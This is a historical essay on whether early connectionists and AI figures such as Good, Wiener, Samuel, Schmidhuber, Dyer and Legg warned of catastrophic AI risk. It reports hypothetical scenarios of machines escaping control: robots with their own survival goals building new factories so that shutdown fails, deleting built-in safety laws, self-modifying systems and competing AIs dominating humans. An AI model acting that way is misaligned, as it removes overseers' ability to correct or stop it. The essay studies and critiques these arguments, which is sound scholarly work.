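I. J. Good's best-known statement on the subject is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long paper for the series *Advances in Computers*. Catalogues date it to 1965 or 1966. The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

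Good's condition that the machine be docile is circular, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, so it would have to cooperate before they knew how to make it cooperate. Good still wanted someone to build it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought one would more likely than not exist before the end of the century. According to a Gizmodo article, later writers who quote his "last invention" passage almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition about docility.

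Most readers now know Good's paper for its passage on the intelligence explosion, but much of it is about the brain. Good proposed a "subassembly" theory of memory and meaning, which modified Hebb's idea that a concept corresponds to the activity of a large group of neurons. In the IBM lecture, he had stressed that a single neuron could belong to a great many such groups. He thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that his theory would explain part of its behaviour. The intelligence explosion thus entered the literature in a paper about artificial neurons, so connectionists could hardly have dismissed it as a concern about a different kind of machine.

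### Machines that nobody told how to behave

McCulloch, who with Pitts had described the first artificial neuron, had most of the same ideas six years before Good's lecture but drew no warning from them. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a lecture to a conference on science, philosophy and religion in New York, McCulloch (1952) imagined machines that learn chess without being told the rules. Each machine has a built-in desire to play and to win. Its opponents walk away whenever it makes an illegal move, so it learns the rules by trial and error.

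McCulloch called a game-playing machine virtuous if its wiring permitted only legal moves, and moral if its program contained the rules. He reserved the word "ethical" for machines that learn the rules by playing, because their creators "have neither told them what they ought to do" nor made them incapable of misbehaving. He saw this freedom mainly as an advantage, since such a machine could learn whatever game its society played. But if an opponent cheated in some consistent way, the machine would take the cheating to be part of the rules.

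McCulloch then turned to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had argued that a machine above a certain level of complexity could assemble a copy of itself from parts around it, although people naturally suppose that machines can only build simpler ones. McCulloch added that, because such a machine can learn, it could also build machines better adapted to their surroundings. He suggested that human beings had evolved in this way, as robots descended from simpler robots "back to the primordial slime".

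Warren McCulloch, a founder of the connectionist tradition, described in a public lecture learning machines that improve on themselves over generations and that nobody has told how to behave. He treated them as a way to study how social values arise and did not discuss what they might do to people. Similarly, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist whose work on adaptive machines McCulloch cited, argued in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) that people could start at once to build machines whose intellectual powers surpassed those of the human brain. He presented this as a natural next step after machines stronger than human muscles. Evidently, people could think of a superhuman machine without also thinking that it might be dangerous.

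### Wiener's argument

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In May 1960 the journal *Science* published an article he had adapted from a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. His main example was a checkers program that the engineer Arthur Samuel had developed at IBM. The program judged a position by adding up features such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, each multiplied by a weight, and it adjusted the weights to fit the record of earlier games. A perceptron unit does much the same with its inputs, so what Wiener thought about the checkers program also applied to Rosenblatt's machine.

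Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued as follows:

1. Machines that learn can go beyond the limits of their designers. The checkers program could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.
2. Such machines work so fast that people may understand what they are doing only long after they have finished.
3. To prevent a disaster, people need to know in time that one is coming. A switch is no use to someone who doesn't know when to press it.
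4. A machine pursues the purpose that people put into it, even where this differs from what they wanted.
5. If the stated purpose is wrong, then, the machine may do irreversible harm before anyone can intervene.

Norbert Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener illustrated the need for timely information with a disease called locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be healthy, but he can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, a person in charge of a very fast machine would have full power to act but no timely information to guide him. As an example of a badly stated purpose, Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsold bottles might bankrupt its owner before he learned he should have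 stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. The military would have to train such a machine on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

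Wiener's warning did not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. He said that machines could escape human control through speed alone, and he expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of thought for a long time. This makes his warning more modest than Good's, but also harder to put off until human-level AI arrives.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to be useful and obedient, but Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have directed their less intelligent Roman masters. As machines improved, he thought, the machine takeover that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted would come nearer.

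### Samuel's objection

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. The passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contains an argument of its own:

1. A machine doesn't work by magic and has no will.
2. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in.
3. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer laid down.
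4. Anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

It follows that a machine cannot turn against people on its own account.

Wiener had anticipated this objection, and his article begins by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put into it. The dispute depends on what "put in" means. Samuel wrote the rules by which his checkers program learned, but he reported in his paper on the experiments that it started with an incomplete list of features whose correct weights were unknown, and that it learned to beat him after eight or ten hours of play. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules and the experience, Samuel's statement is true but isn't reassuring, because people don't foresee everything that follows from their instructions. If it covers only what the programmer foresaw, his own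 program is a counterexample. In 1962 Good wrote that a similar cliché, that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, had "begun to wear thin", and he cited Samuel's work among others on the progress of learning programs.

Wiener's main argument does not require a machine with a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner because it carries out exactly the purpose he gave it. Samuel's point that a machine's intentions come from its programmer is close to Wiener's premise about stated purposes, and even if Samuel is right, a programmer who states those purposes badly can still be harmed.

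Samuel has a stronger case against Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves. An intelligent slave is hard to control because he has a life and wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think a machine would acquire these just by becoming more efficient. Without such a reason, the comparison shows only that intelligent agents with their own aims are hard to control. The underlying disagreement was about whether a machine could come to have aims its designers did not intend, and neither man had an experiment that could settle it.

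Samuel still rejected Wiener's warning 20 years after answering it in public. In March 1981 he sent comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers to P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. In drafts of these comments, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". He held this view even though he expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought beyond them, and he remarked that Wiener would have worried even more had he foreseen the new chips. Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, is an unusually clear example of a researcher who knew about the warning but did not believe it. He was not a connectionist, but a connectionist who had read the exchange could have been satisfied with his answer and seen no need to write another.

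### Who could have read them

Wiener's warning was the easiest to come across. It appeared in *Science*, which reached researchers in every field, and newspapers reported both his warnings and Samuel's reply, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. An American working on perceptrons in 1960 could have encountered the argument without reading anything technical.

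Good's lecture had a smaller but relevant audience. Researchers at IBM had already tested Hebb's theory on a large computer, and Good discussed their work along with Rosenblatt's. His 1962 essay reached at least the edge of the field, since the next chapter in the book was by Oliver Selfridge, who had designed a learning system for recognising patterns. Selfridge may not have read Good's essay. In his own chapter, he wrote about unemployment caused by automation and proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job.

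Neither Good nor Wiener belonged to the circle that built neural networks, which may have limited their influence. Good was a statistician who commented on Rosenblatt's work from outside. Wiener had broken with McCulloch. Good said in his lecture that Wiener had told him McCulloch and Pitts based their model neurons on Wiener's earlier unpublished work, which suggests one sore point between Wiener and McCulloch. The break made McCulloch less likely to pass Wiener's worries on to students and colleagues, though they could still read them in print.

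There is much less evidence that the connectionists of the 1980s knew of these warnings. They certainly looked back to this period. Von Foerster (1989), in his preface to a collection of McCulloch's work, traced a $300 million American research programme on neural networks to one of McCulloch's ideas. But McCulloch's lecture on ethical robots discussed machines that improve on themselves and gave no warning about them. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, repeated Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, but Vinge was not a connectionist. Richard Sutton, who worked on networks that learn from reward, has a copy of Good's paper on his personal website, according to organism.earth's page on the paper. The copy is undated, so it doesn't show whether he had read the paper before 2012 or what he thought of it.

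A reference to Good or Wiener in a connectionist's work would be good evidence that its author knew the argument, but research papers leave out too much for us to infer ignorance from a missing reference. The whole field can hardly have been unaware of the danger in 1960, when Wiener's warning had just appeared in *Science* and the newspapers. It is much more plausible that a student who began training networks in 1985 had never thought of it. He could have learned backpropagation and read everything his supervisor recommended without hearing of either man's warning.

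## What neural network researchers did say about danger before 2012

The clearest statements about catastrophic risk by people who worked on neural networks date from 2011 and early 2012. Most were replies to Alexander Kruel, a reader of the community blog LessWrong, who emailed scientists to find out how academics saw the risks from AI. Some dismissed the danger or left it for later. Others accepted with surprising calm that machines would take over from people. Outright warnings came mostly from people at the edge of the field, and a few predate Kruel's interviews.

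### Kruel's email

Kruel told the people he wrote to that he was not a journalist, represented no publication and had no formal academic position. He said he had no fixed rule for choosing them. He wrote to scientists with many citations or a good reputation, people listed on Wikipedia, authors he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and people whom LessWrong readers suggested. He published every answer he had permission to publish.

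AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts interviewed and says the series probably ended in 2012. LessWrong's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* gives 2013 as the last year, so a few answers may have come after the ImageNet result. At least three of the 37 had worked on neural networks: Jürgen Schmidhuber, Michael Dyer and Leo Pape. Kruel published Schmidhuber's answers in June 2011 and Dyer's and Pape's in early 2012.

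For one question, respondents estimated the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming favourable political and economic development and no global catastrophe. Twenty gave all three years, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

None of the three neural network researchers was among the twenty. Schmidhuber's published answers contain no dates, Dyer declined to give percentages, and Pape expected human-level AI to take at least several hundred years. The sample behind the medians also leans towards people with a professional stake in early success. Of the 27 respondents whose predictions were detailed enough to use, AI Impacts classes ten as researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims to build machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Carl Shulman,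 a LessWrong commenter who had followed earlier surveys of such researchers, thought they tended to give their own approach a good chance of succeeding in the next few decades and everyone else's very little chance after that.

In the early form of the question about danger, Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction *given* "badly done AI", meaning AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved to be harmless. This is a conditional probability, which is easy to confuse with the overall risk. If a respondent thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone will build such a machine this century, and a one in five chance that it would then kill everybody, her answer should be 20 per cent, although the overall risk she sees is only 2 per cent. Somebody who answers "near zero" may mean that the machine would be safe, or may have ignored the condition because they see no prospect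 of such a machine. Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, wrote "From where I sit today, near zero", which could mean either.

Kruel revised his questions as he went along. According to LessWrong, he twice asked the blog's readers for improvements and made changes both times. He also added "within 100 years" after one respondent, Kevin Korb of Monash University, objected that the probability of humans eventually going extinct is 1. The respondents therefore did not all answer the same question, and it would be a mistake to tally their answers together.

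Most respondents seem to have found extinction by AI implausible. Pat Hayes, a veteran of symbolic AI, was the bluntest: "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." The neural network researchers disagreed with him and with each other.

### Schmidhuber on friendly machines

Schmidhuber was the best-known connectionist to reply to Kruel, who posted under the name XiXiDu. Kruel introduced him as a researcher who wants to build an optimal scientist and then retire. In XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), Schmidhuber answered "Low for the next few months" when asked how likely badly done AI was to wipe people out. But he thought the probability was high for the next few decades that an AI of human level or below could modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours or days, mostly because some of his own group's work seemed to be "almost there".

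He mainly meant the Gödel machine, a design he had published in 2003 for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. The program starts with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and a procedure that searches for mathematical proofs. It can change its code only after proving that the change will raise its expected score, given the computing time available. Since the proof-searching procedure is part of the code, the program can improve that too.

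The Gödel machine gives Good's idea of a machine that improves itself a precise form and adds a safeguard, but the safeguard protects only the machine's score on its utility function. If the owner of Wiener's bottle factory gave a Gödel machine a utility function that rewards output, each rewrite of its own code would make it better at producing bottles, regardless of the effect on the owner. The machine's proofs would not show whether he had chosen the right function.

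"Almost there" was also generous. Schmidhuber suggested starting the machine with an algorithm by Marcus Hutter, a theorist whose work he had supported with a grant. For a well-defined problem, Hutter's algorithm needs at most about

(1 + *ε*) × *t* + *c*

steps. Here *t* is the time taken by the fastest method that provably solves the problem, *ε* is a positive number as small as one likes, and *c* is a constant that depends on the kind of problem but not on the particular case. When *t* is large enough, *c* hardly matters, and Schmidhuber concluded that the blueprint of a universal AI already existed. But *c* can be enormous. If it were 10³⁰, a computer running a trillion steps a second would need 10¹⁸ seconds to get through it, which is more than twice the age of the universe. Schmidhuber knew about this problem and joked that it was the only reason not to quit computer science. He thought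 that researchers might soon get round it on hardware about as powerful as a human brain.

Kruel then asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Schmidhuber answered by quoting one of his own papers. He had written that all attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed", because somebody will eventually post a practical recipe for self-improving AI into which anyone can plug any utility function. He predicted that many users would give their machines many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals help machines to multiply and dominate. The survivors would decide in hindsight which values count as good, since "only survivors promote their values".

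This is loss of control in nearly the full sense, because machines with aims opposed to people's compete for dominance and nobody can correct them. The passage came from a paper, so Schmidhuber had already put the idea in writing for colleagues before Kruel asked. That makes him an exception to the silence, but he didn't call for caution in his answers. He presented the contest among machines as something that would happen, much as a biologist might describe one species replacing another.

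LessWrong readers quickly found two weak points. jimrandomh agreed with the forecast but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that anyone who finds such a recipe should not publish it. Secrecy might only delay matters if other laboratories could find the recipe themselves, but a delay would be worthwhile if people used it to look for a way to keep control. Another reader, loup-vaillant, saw a tension between a very fast rise to superhuman intelligence and a world with many competing machines. If the first machine can outstrip everybody within days, it may take over before it has any rivals. Schmidhuber's contest can happen only if improvement is slower or many machines start at nearly the same time. Posting the recipe online might bring about the latter.

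His last step is the least convincing. Survivors get to say which values are good, but saying so doesn't make them right, and the people the machines replaced would have had good reason to disagree.

Kruel also asked how aware AI researchers were of possible risks. Schmidhuber replied, "Some are interested in this, but most don't think it's relevant right now." This is one insider's impression, from the period, of AI researchers in general, not a survey of connectionists. Taken literally, it means that most of his colleagues thought the danger could wait, but he may have been politely describing people who thought the whole subject was silly.

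Schmidhuber's openness seems to have reduced his credibility somewhat, even with this audience. Daniel Burfoot, a commenter, said he sometimes used the word "Schmidhubristic" when talking to "other AI people". He thought people would probably take Schmidhuber more seriously if he didn't make remarks like the one about his own work. Shulman thought Schmidhuber liked to present his research in its most exciting light. Two blog comments are weak evidence, but both men were interested in the risk and still discounted what Schmidhuber said about it.

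### Dyer and the robot factories

Michael Dyer, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent his career trying to make computers understand language. He began with symbolic programs that read stories and later also built connectionist models. He served on the editorial board of the journal *Connection Science*, but his symbolic work makes him a borderline example of a neural network researcher.

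Dyer did not think the danger was close. He recalled that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to match people before the middle of the century, and thought this was at least 50 years too early. He believed that people dominate the planet because they understand language, and that machines would have to understand it too before they could take over. He was unimpressed by how well Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, understood language. It could connect a clue about Kitty Hawk with the Wright brothers by searching for texts where the words occurred together, but it could not read a child's story and explain what the characters wanted.

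He called the eventual loss of human dominance "a foregone conclusion" and put its probability at 100 per cent. He thought people would escape extinction only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around".

He argued that living creatures are too well adapted to their own planets to survive the journey between stars, so any civilisation that lasts long enough will build synthetic minds to make the trip. If a flying saucer ever landed on Earth, he thought there was a 99.99 per cent chance that a synthetic being would step out. His argument supports the claim that advanced civilisations build intelligent machines, but it doesn't show that the builders lose control of them, since a civilisation could send robots to the stars and still run its own affairs.

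Dyer's answer to another of Kruel's questions comes closer to filling the gap. He thought that a robot that can't copy itself is probably not very dangerous, unless it is built for war. He saw more danger in robots that can, because they could redesign themselves with each generation, pass on the improvements directly and so evolve very quickly. He compared a factory making robots to a queen bee laying eggs, and thought people could stop it as long as they controlled its energy and materials. But if the robots were clever enough to build a second factory and secure supplies for it, as a hive splits to found a new one, switching off the first would no longer stop them. He also thought robots would follow goals of their own, including survival, particularly in outer space, and that these would conflict with human goals. The novelist Isaac Asimov had imagined built-in laws that forbid robots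 to harm people, but Dyer thought such laws too weak and expected robots to remove them when they designed their successors.

The argument gives a reason why a machine would have wishes of its own, which Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves did not. Designers would give it the goal of surviving because they wanted it to work far from home. The argument is weakest where it claims that robots would remove Asimov's laws. A robot that wanted to obey the laws would have no wish to delete them, so the prediction assumes that the laws are limits imposed on the robot's goals and not part of the goals themselves.

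Dyer's answers suggest that he had almost certainly thought about loss of control. He believed in it more firmly than almost anyone else Kruel interviewed. But he sounds like someone discussing the distant future of the galaxy, and he did not urge his colleagues to do anything differently.

### Dismissal and delay

Leo Pape worked in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI research institute, and his interests included recurrent neural networks, in which units feed back on one another. He disagreed with Schmidhuber on nearly every point. Pape thought that human-level intelligence needed a body and that building one would take long, hard work, whatever the theory said, and he suggested that Kruel put his questions to roboticists. He said he didn't know what "massive superhuman intelligence" was, what it would be for or how anyone would measure it.

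When Kruel asked how aware people were of the risks, Pape replied that people overestimated them because they believed AI was much more capable than it was. He blamed films, and scientists who oversold their work in papers and in the media. But he also wrote that people already used AI in their war machines, so it was not impossible that machines would help to bring about human extinction. He was describing people misusing AI in war on a catastrophic scale.

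Connectionists did not share a single view, as the disagreement between Pape and Schmidhuber shows. The two worked in the same institute on related kinds of network, yet their answers differed by centuries on timing and almost completely on whether the subject was worth anyone's attention.

By mid-June 2011 most of the experts Kruel had written to had not replied, and a few who had replied asked him not to publish their answers. He paraphrased four of these answers without names. One expert thought that people worried about a sudden leap in machine intelligence were thoughtful but naive about the nature of thinking. Another said that some people held stronger opinions than the evidence justified. A third feared that people would come to depend on AI and lose their mental abilities, as drivers with satellite navigation were forgetting how to read maps.

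The fourth expert took the risk seriously. This person thought that an AI could in principle take over the world, but that AI posed no threat at present, that the matter would become more pressing at some point, and that in the meantime people were much more likely to destroy themselves by other means. This is a clear case of deferred danger and a minor case of withheld danger, because the expert told Kruel but did not want to tell the public. The motive is unknown, but it might have been fear of ridicule or just reluctance to appear on an unfamiliar blog. The first two experts also kept their answers from the public, and they were sceptics, so experts who wanted privacy were not always worried about AI. Nobody outside the correspondence knows whether any of the four worked on neural networks.

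LessWrong lists the people who gave interviews but not those who ignored Kruel's email, so we can't tell whether he wrote to Hinton or LeCun and got no answer, or never wrote to them.

### Sutton on giving machines responsibility

Unlike the others, Richard Sutton was not responding to a question about danger. In November 2001 he published some short essays on his website about the state of AI. The first, *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (Sutton, 2001), argued that AI had gone astray by neglecting its essential aim, which was to turn over responsibility for an AI system's decision-making and organisation to the system itself. This objective resembles one that Wiener feared. Sutton wrote that existing systems were limited because "we have failed to turn over responsibility for them to them".

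Sutton was concerned about maintenance, though out of context that sounds like a plan for losing control. A large AI system contains so much knowledge that some of it is inevitably wrong. If people have to find and fix the errors, the system can't grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. In a second essay three days later, he proposed that an AI can build up and maintain only as much knowledge as it can check by itself.

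He illustrated this with a robot that uses a visual detector to recognize chairs. People have to tell the robot when the detector is wrong, unless it can also try to sit down and measure whether it has succeeded. It can then correct the detector on its own. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program that used a neural network, similarly assessed and improved its own method of scoring positions, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue relied on a scoring method that people had tuned.

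Verification of this kind keeps a machine's beliefs accurate, which makes it better at pursuing bad ends as well as good ones. It does not address Wiener's worry that the machine's ends might be the wrong ones. In another essay, Sutton described purpose as varying the means to achieve fixed ends, but he did not ask there who would fix the ends or what would happen if they chose badly.

Sutton contrasts even more sharply with Weizenbaum. Both observed that computer systems could outgrow human understanding. Weizenbaum took this as a reason to keep some decisions away from computers, while Sutton saw the limits of human understanding as a bottleneck and wanted machines that could get past it. Someone who shares Sutton's view has no need to suppress a worry about control, because they see a machine's growing independence as success. That would explain some of the field's silence even if researchers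 didn't fear ridicule, though two essays can't show how common the view was.

### Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Sejnowski and Werbos

It is unclear whether the most prominent connectionists said anything comparable before 2012. Kruel's published interviews don't include Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Terrence Sejnowski or Paul Werbos. Obvious places to look for such remarks include old newspaper interviews, recorded lectures and *Talking Nets*, a book of interviews with neural network pioneers that James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld published in 1998. In it, Hinton, Sejnowski, Werbos and others talk at length about their lives and ideas.

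By his own account, Hinton began his public campaign about the dangers of AI when he left Google at the end of April 2023. He said in a 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh that he used his departure to warn about these dangers, above all the threat to human existence, and that he had talked to the media about it a great deal since then. The interview does not show what he believed in 1985 or 2005, and he may have made earlier passing remarks that he didn't think worth recalling.

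### Warnings from the edge of the field

Some people who worked with neural networks did warn of danger, and two of them wrote books about it. Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had edited technical volumes on using neural networks in control engineering. In *March of the Machines* (1997), a book for the general public, he argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and then dominate them, and he described a world of 2050 in which this had happened. Warwick built small mobile robots that learned from experience, and he regarded them as early steps towards the machines he feared.

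Hugo de Garis spent much of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. He planned to produce many small neural networks by simulated evolution, in which a computer generates variants, keeps the best performers and varies them again, and then to join the networks together on special hardware. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to stop this for fear that the machines might exterminate people, and the two sides would fight a war that killed billions. He kept trying to build artificial brains despite this prediction.

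In de Garis's scenario, people do most of the killing before the machines exist. It still counts as catastrophic risk, and it depends on loss of control, which the Terrans go to war to prevent. Warwick's warning is simpler, but its main step is doubtful. He inferred, largely from the way people dominate less intelligent animals, that more intelligent machines would dominate people. Like Wiener's comparison with clever slaves, this assumes that the machines would have interests of their own.

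Shane Legg came to the subject from theory. He defended his doctoral thesis in Lugano in June 2008, supervised by Hutter and co-supervised by Schmidhuber, according to a notice from the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). The thesis concerned AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it provides a standard for measuring machines that could exist. The thesis ends with the wider implications of superintelligent machines, according to its abstract (Legg, *Machine super intelligence*, 2008). Legg thought that such a machine would have almost absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster.

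Legg was more specific in his 2011 interview with Kruel. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* notes that the interview took place a year after DeepMind was founded. Legg gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of its arrival at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. If a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, he expected it to do so efficiently, without prolonged suffering.

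Legg also argued against trying to solve the whole problem yet. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, let alone on how a human-level machine would work, so it was difficult to make one safe in advance. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be "very shaky". One objection is that people might learn how to build the machine and how to make it dangerous at the same time, which would leave no time for safety work. A LessWrong reader similarly objected that one can study a range of possible designs and check their safety without building any.

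Legg blamed culture more than money for how few people worked on the danger. He expected the serious study of AGI risks to remain on the fringe until people believed human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes. He also saw a drawback in wider awareness. By the time mainstream researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking, and an arms race could follow.

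Warwick, de Garis and Legg are debatable examples of neural network researchers. Warwick used neural networks mainly as tools for controlling machines. De Garis did want to produce intelligence with neural networks, but he shaped them through simulated evolution instead of having them learn from examples in the usual way. Legg's thesis was not about neural networks, but in *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated interview by the writer Jonathan Despres, he listed advanced neural network architectures among his interests, alongside the safety of advanced AI.

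Leaving all three out because they were not mainstream would make the claim of silence true by definition, since anyone who spoke about the danger would no longer be counted. But if they are included, the whole group should be widened by the same standard. If control engineers who used neural networks count, so do the thousands of other engineers, physicists and bankers who used them and never mentioned catastrophe. As an invented example, if a core group of 200 connectionists produced three notable statements of the danger and a wider group of 5,000 produced six, the number of statements would double, but the share of researchers who made one would fall from 1.5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Any realistic numbers would also show the share falling.

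Warwick, de Garis and Legg show that neural network researchers did sometimes discuss danger before 2012. The dates of these statements matter more than their number. Warwick's book appeared in 1997, and the other statements came later, most of them after 2000, so they don't help explain why *Parallel Distributed Processing* and other neural network work said so little about danger in the 1980s, when the movement was most confident.

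### Military use and unreliable networks

Connectionists were more willing to discuss dangers closer to their own work. Hinton objected to military use. He left Carnegie Mellon University for the University of Toronto in 1987, and *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that he left because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then paid for most American AI research. This account of his motive appeared decades after the move, and it concerns misuse by armies rather than loss of control.

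Concerns about reliability are better documented, in technical papers of the time. A trained network will produce an answer for any input, even one nothing like its training examples, and the answer may look as confident as any other. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem at Carnegie Mellon with ALVINN, a network that steered a van using camera images of the road. In a 1993 paper, *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, he had the network also reproduce the camera image from the activity of its hidden units. It could do this well on familiar kinds of road, so a poor reproduction was a sign that the road was unlike those in its training and that the network's steering deserved less trust.

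Christopher Bishop, then a leading British researcher on neural networks, proposed a more general test in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). His method estimates how densely the training examples cover each region of the input space. If a new input falls in a region with very few examples, the system flags the network's output as unreliable. By 2001 the subject was established enough for Britain's Health and Safety Executive to publish *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks*, a report by Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University on applications where a failure could injure someone.

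All this work assumed that a person or a conventional control system could take over when the network met a situation it could not handle. In Pomerleau's vehicle, for example, a human driver could take the wheel. The researchers were also answering a question that a customer or regulator was likely to ask, and they had a method to offer. Their papers show that connectionists could write about danger in the ordinary course of their work when those conditions were met. But no customer or regulator was likely to ask about loss of control, and researchers had no method for addressing it.

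Pape was one of the few to connect the two subjects. When Kruel asked him about making AI provably friendly, he answered that proof is for mathematics, not for actual machines. He said people could not prove anything about how even their simplest machines operated, and that air travel would be a lot safer if they could. He therefore rejected the demand for proof. But aircraft became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and engineers could correct the fault before the next flight, and people might not get a second attempt with a machine that had escaped their control.

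## Wariness of hype after the perceptron

In 1958 newspapers likened Rosenblatt's perceptron to Frankenstein's monster, and by 1961 he was complaining that such headlines had turned scientists against his research. One explanation for why later connectionists rarely discussed catastrophic risk is that they had supposedly learned from this episode that boasting harmed their field, and warning that a machine is dangerous sounds much like boasting about its power. Whether this explanation holds depends on what Rosenblatt claimed, what harm the claims did, and whether later connectionists became more modest.

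### The Navy's announcement

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research (ONR) held a press event in Washington to announce its funding of Rosenblatt's work. Rosenblatt appeared with Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the funding. Nobody had built a perceptron yet, so Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM 704 computer. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reproduces parts of the press coverage. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected its machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In a second article, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He said that instant translation of speech between languages was only one more step away, though a difficult one. A writer for *The New Yorker* called the perceptron the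 first serious rival to the human brain.

The demonstration was modest. The simulated perceptron classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 correct. Olazaran points out that it had learned only about position. It classified images by how much they overlapped on its retina, so it would have treated a triangle on the left the same as a square on the left.

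Some of the excitement came from Rosenblatt himself, not just from reporters. Rosenblatt (1958) wrote in *Research Trends*, his laboratory's magazine, that readers were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". In an interview with *The New Yorker*, quoted in the book review *Frank Rosenblatt in Passing*, he said that a non-biological object would for the first time organise its surroundings in a meaningful way. The next year he wrote that the perceptron was the first machine capable of having original ideas.

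Rosenblatt used the phrase "without any human training or control" to mean that the machine would need no teacher, which he thought was its main attraction. Wiener would have taken it as a reason for alarm. Later in the same article, Rosenblatt conceded that the perceptron he had developed so far could not learn without a teacher, because it ended up giving the same answer to every input. It did better with one. He calculated that a perceptron with two sets of 100 middle units, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right about 92 per cent of the time on shapes from its training and 85 per cent of the time on new ones. With unlimited training, both rates would settle at about 89 per cent, and only a larger machine could improve on that.

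In 1958, bold claims were helping to pay for the research. Yovits told Olazaran in an interview three decades later that ONR had welcomed the publicity, because a government organisation needs public support and gains more of it by publicising good work. Good, who had ranked the name "perceptron" and the resulting publicity among Rosenblatt's main contributions, would have agreed.

### Rosenblatt's complaint

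Rosenblatt (1962) regretted the coverage. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, dated March 1961, he compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He quoted a headline from a newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", and remarked that such headlines were "hardly designed to inspire scientific confidence". (Rosenblatt seems to have run two lines of the headline together, since the paper probably did not mean that a robot had designed the monster.) Open Book Collective's page for a book about the perceptron gives another headline from 1958: "Shades of Frankenstein!"

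Rosenblatt gave three reasons for the hostility of other scientists. One was the press, and another, he admitted, was that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour. The third, which he considered perhaps the most important, was that critics had judged the perceptron as an invention for recognising patterns, when it was "first and foremost a brain model" and a simplified one. This was a considerable retreat from the machine he had announced in 1958.

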